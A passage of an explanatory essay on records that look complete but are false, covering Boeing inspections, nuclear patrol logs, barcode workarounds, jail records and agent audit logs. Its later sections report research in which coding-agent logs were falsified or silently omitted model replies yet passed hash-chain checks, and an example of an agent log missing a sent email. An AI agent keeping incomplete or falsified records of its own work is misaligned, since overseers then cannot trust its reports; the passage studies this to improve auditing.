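His point about the length of the day does apply here. If the log shows a reviewer spending three minutes on each of 400 requests in a day, the total is 20 hours and something is clearly wrong. But 55 seconds on each, enough to read all five items for the deletion, totals a believable 6.1 hours. With only 20 requests a day, the limit would rarely expose anyone. The software also has to count viewing time for only one window at a time, or a reviewer could open ten requests together and collect ten minutes of viewing time every minute.

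Beller says that Meta tells engineers exactly what it captures and doesn't use DAT to evaluate individuals. Those conditions probably matter as much as the choice of measure.

### Signing for work that nobody did

In April 2024, Boeing told the FAA that it might not have completed required inspections on some 787 aircraft. The inspections check whether the electrical bonding and grounding are adequate where the wings join the body. *Boeing faces new FAA probe* (Johnson, 2024) quotes an email in which the head of the 787 programme wrote that several people had recorded the test as completed without performing it. Boeing's engineers concluded that there was no immediate danger to flights, and the FAA opened an investigation into whether employees had falsified records.

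The problem was discovered because a worker noticed something irregular and told a manager. An auditor who read only the paperwork would have seen a completed test whether or not anyone had done it. The FAA still depends partly on Boeing's own checks. In July, the agency announced that Boeing could again issue the airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, under its oversight, after months of data showed consistent production quality (FAA, 2026).

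Nuclear plants had a similar problem in the early 1990s. Operators walk set routes and write down instrument readings, and fire watches patrol areas where the normal fire protection isn't fully working. Many doors on these routes record who passes through. *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*, a letter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that door records contradicted at least one written log at about 30 sites.

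Some causes were more mundane than fraud. Some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round, not necessarily them. At several plants, when a shift required several rounds, operators did the first one rigorously and the second much less so. At one plant, operators couldn't reasonably finish in the time provided, partly because they had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing. The shop would create the same problem if it required a reviewer to read 400 requests in full during a four-hour shift.

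Enforcement doesn't always solve the problem. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, seven people deliberately skipped hourly fire patrols and falsified their logs, and a supervisor who received information about it deliberately did nothing. The company agreed to reforms in 2016. According to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, the regulator cited the plant again in 2019 because staff had repeatedly failed to tour all the areas they were responsible for.

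### Barcodes that nobody scanned at the bedside

Hospital barcode systems are meant to make records hard to falsify. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software compares both with the prescription. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), observers accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses departed from the procedure in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%), although they knew they were being observed.

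If a nurse skips the scan, an auditor can see the gap in the record. But if the nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode instead of the one on the wristband, the record looks perfect even if the medicine then goes to the wrong person. The equivalent at the shop would be running the refund query on a saved test list, which is one reason for the log to name the list.

Most of these nurses were probably trying to get their work done, not to deceive anyone. Some patients had no barcode on their wristbands. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) lists 31 causes of workarounds, including smudged labels and faulty scanners. An approval screen on which the filter takes 20 seconds to open would encourage similar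 workarounds.

An accurate signature can also hide how little checking took place. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* covers 1,630 doses given after a barcode system was introduced. Staff signed for 96.6% of them electronically, but scanned the medicine for only 55.9% and the patient for only 13.6%. The signatures may all have been truthful, since they recorded that the patient had received the medicine, but they were not proof of scanning.

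### What happens when a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Suppose that full coverage, meaning the record shows every item was opened, appears in 80% of the reviews that catch a bad request and 40% of those that miss one. An auditor can learn something from coverage because it is twice as common in the successful reviews. Then the company starts paying a bonus for full coverage, and careless reviewers install a script that opens every item. Full coverage rises to 95% in both groups, which looks like an improvement, but an auditor can no longer use it to tell the two groups apart.

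Wells Fargo had a much larger case before the keyboard one. In 2016, it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The number of accounts per customer was presumably a fair sign of good service until the bank started demanding more accounts.

Some hospitals now set targets for barcode scans. In Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau's *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (2025), the goal was for each nurse to scan both the wristband and the medicine at least 95% of the time. Such a target may be a sensible response to low scan rates, and most nurses will presumably meet it by scanning the real wristband, but scanning a copy of the wristband counts toward it equally.

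Keeping such measures out of individual performance reviews removes one motive for gaming them, but managers and the firm still have theirs. New York City's rules require its jails to process and house new arrivals within 24 hours, a limit that applies to the jail system rather than to individual officers. *Rikers Staff Tampered With Records, Hiding Intake Rule Violations, Documents Show* (New York Focus, 2022) reports that staff at the Rikers Island jail complex altered electronic records to hide violations of this limit. Over two days in June, they changed the records of at least 17 people to show custody starting later than it had.

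The shop's promise never to rank staff by viewing time also has to be one that reviewers believe. After a bad deletion, an investigator will still look up one person's log, and that alone might lead a cautious reviewer to keep the filter open a little longer. The promise would be more convincing if managers couldn't see individual figures.

A target may achieve little even if everyone meets it honestly, as with the seven-minute colonoscopy policy. A target for catching seeded errors is safer because reviewers have to find errors to meet it, provided the target also counts false alarms.

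### Logs that are intact but false

Tamper-evident logs make later changes to a record detectable. In a common design called a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and rebuild the chain. To guard against this, the organization can regularly send the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to an outside party. An auditor can then detect any later change to the entries that came before the checkpoint.

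This would probably have exposed the changes at Rikers if the system had logged the original times. It would not have exposed the Boeing test entries, because they were already false when the workers made them.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the same weakness in logs of agents' work. They added a hash chain to the record kept by the software of aider, a coding agent. They then made the software falsify the record as it ran, leaving out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and inserting a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

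A log can also omit important events even when no one is dishonest. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, sometimes rejects a reply from the model, for instance because it contains several tool calls instead of one. It then prompts the model again and records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the saved records did not show that anything was missing.

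Reading records more carefully is not a reliable way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals. Human readers, judging in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another AI flagged 85% of the altered copies, but only because it flagged far more records overall, including 42% of the originals.

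Zhao distinguishes integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from completeness (none are missing). In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four. Improving or rechecking the signatures couldn't reveal the fourth email, because the agent's log never contained it. Deletion causes a similar problem. *Agentic process evidence* acknowledges that its signed format reveals edits but doesn't prevent anyone from deleting a record.

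### Comparing two records

Finding the missing email takes a second record that the agent doesn't write. Dai and colleagues built one by logging, outside the agent's software, the messages that passed to and from the model and the actions the agent took. They compared this log with the agent's record to find what the record had left out or made up. In their strictest test, with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. With so few clean records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

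Few teams could do this with what they have now. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. AI models did this part of the audit, and the human spot checks didn't cover this finding.

The shop can likewise compare its approval log with the database's own list of deletions. A deletion without an approval may mean that the agent bypassed the reviewer. If an approval has no matching deletion, the entry may have been invented or the job may have failed.

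It can check some of the reviewer's activity in the same way. If the reviewer's browser reports that they opened the filter, the server should have a record of sending it. This works only if the server sends the filter when the reviewer clicks to open it. Many web pages load everything at the start to save time, in which case the server's record would be the same whether or not the reviewer opened anything. Even if the two records match, they show only that the filter reached the screen.

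The second record also has to be working before anything goes wrong. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog investigated the night in August 2019 when the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in a federal jail in New York (DOJ OIG, 2023). Staff in his unit did none of the required prisoner counts after 4 p.m. and no half-hourly rounds after about 10:40 p.m., but filled in forms saying they had done both. Nearly all the cameras in and around the unit had stopped recording in late July, so investigators had little video to compare with the forms. By contrast, Rayman describes a case at Rikers in which security video contradicted a logbook that seemed to place an officer at their post. The officer had been away for two hours and 15 minutes.

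A mismatch is a reason to ask questions and doesn't prove misconduct. In Zhao's example, the agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Similarly, a nuclear operator could have walked through a door that a colleague held open. If the second record is missing, Zhao's method leaves the question undecided instead of counting the gap as a violation.

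Two records are also much less useful if one person can change both. If one administrator runs both the shop's approval software and its database, they could add a false approval and a matching query. The shop itself could do the same, so an outside auditor needs at least one record held by someone else, such as a cloud provider or a bank.

### Checking a random sample

Checking a random sample of entries can deter cheating, even though nobody has time to check them all. At the Oyster Creek nuclear plant, an ongoing random comparison of door records with operators' rounds showed that several operators had falsified log entries, according to the NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records*.

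Suppose a reviewer invents 10% of the checks they report, and an auditor can always tell an invented check from a real one. A random sample of 20 checks has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of including at least one invention. A sample of 29 raises the chance to 95%. If the reviewer invents only 1% of the checks, a sample of 29 has only about a 25% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a reviewer who invents checks regularly, but it is likely to miss a single false entry, even one that preceded a disaster.

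The shop could also have a second person repeat a random selection of reviews without seeing the first decision. This tests reviewers on real requests, so there is no planted error for them to recognise, but it finds errors much more slowly than seeding. If the shop repeated 20 of its 400 daily reviews and 1% of requests were bad, the second person would see one bad request a week. If the first reviewer catches 15% of bad requests and the second catches 40%, the second person would find a wrongly approved request only about once every 15 working days.

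The second reviewer can cut corners too, especially if they expect to agree with the first. The shop could plant a few known errors among the repeat reviews to catch this. It should also delay any deletion selected for a second review until that review is finished, since finding the 312 refunds afterwards would be too late for the customers.
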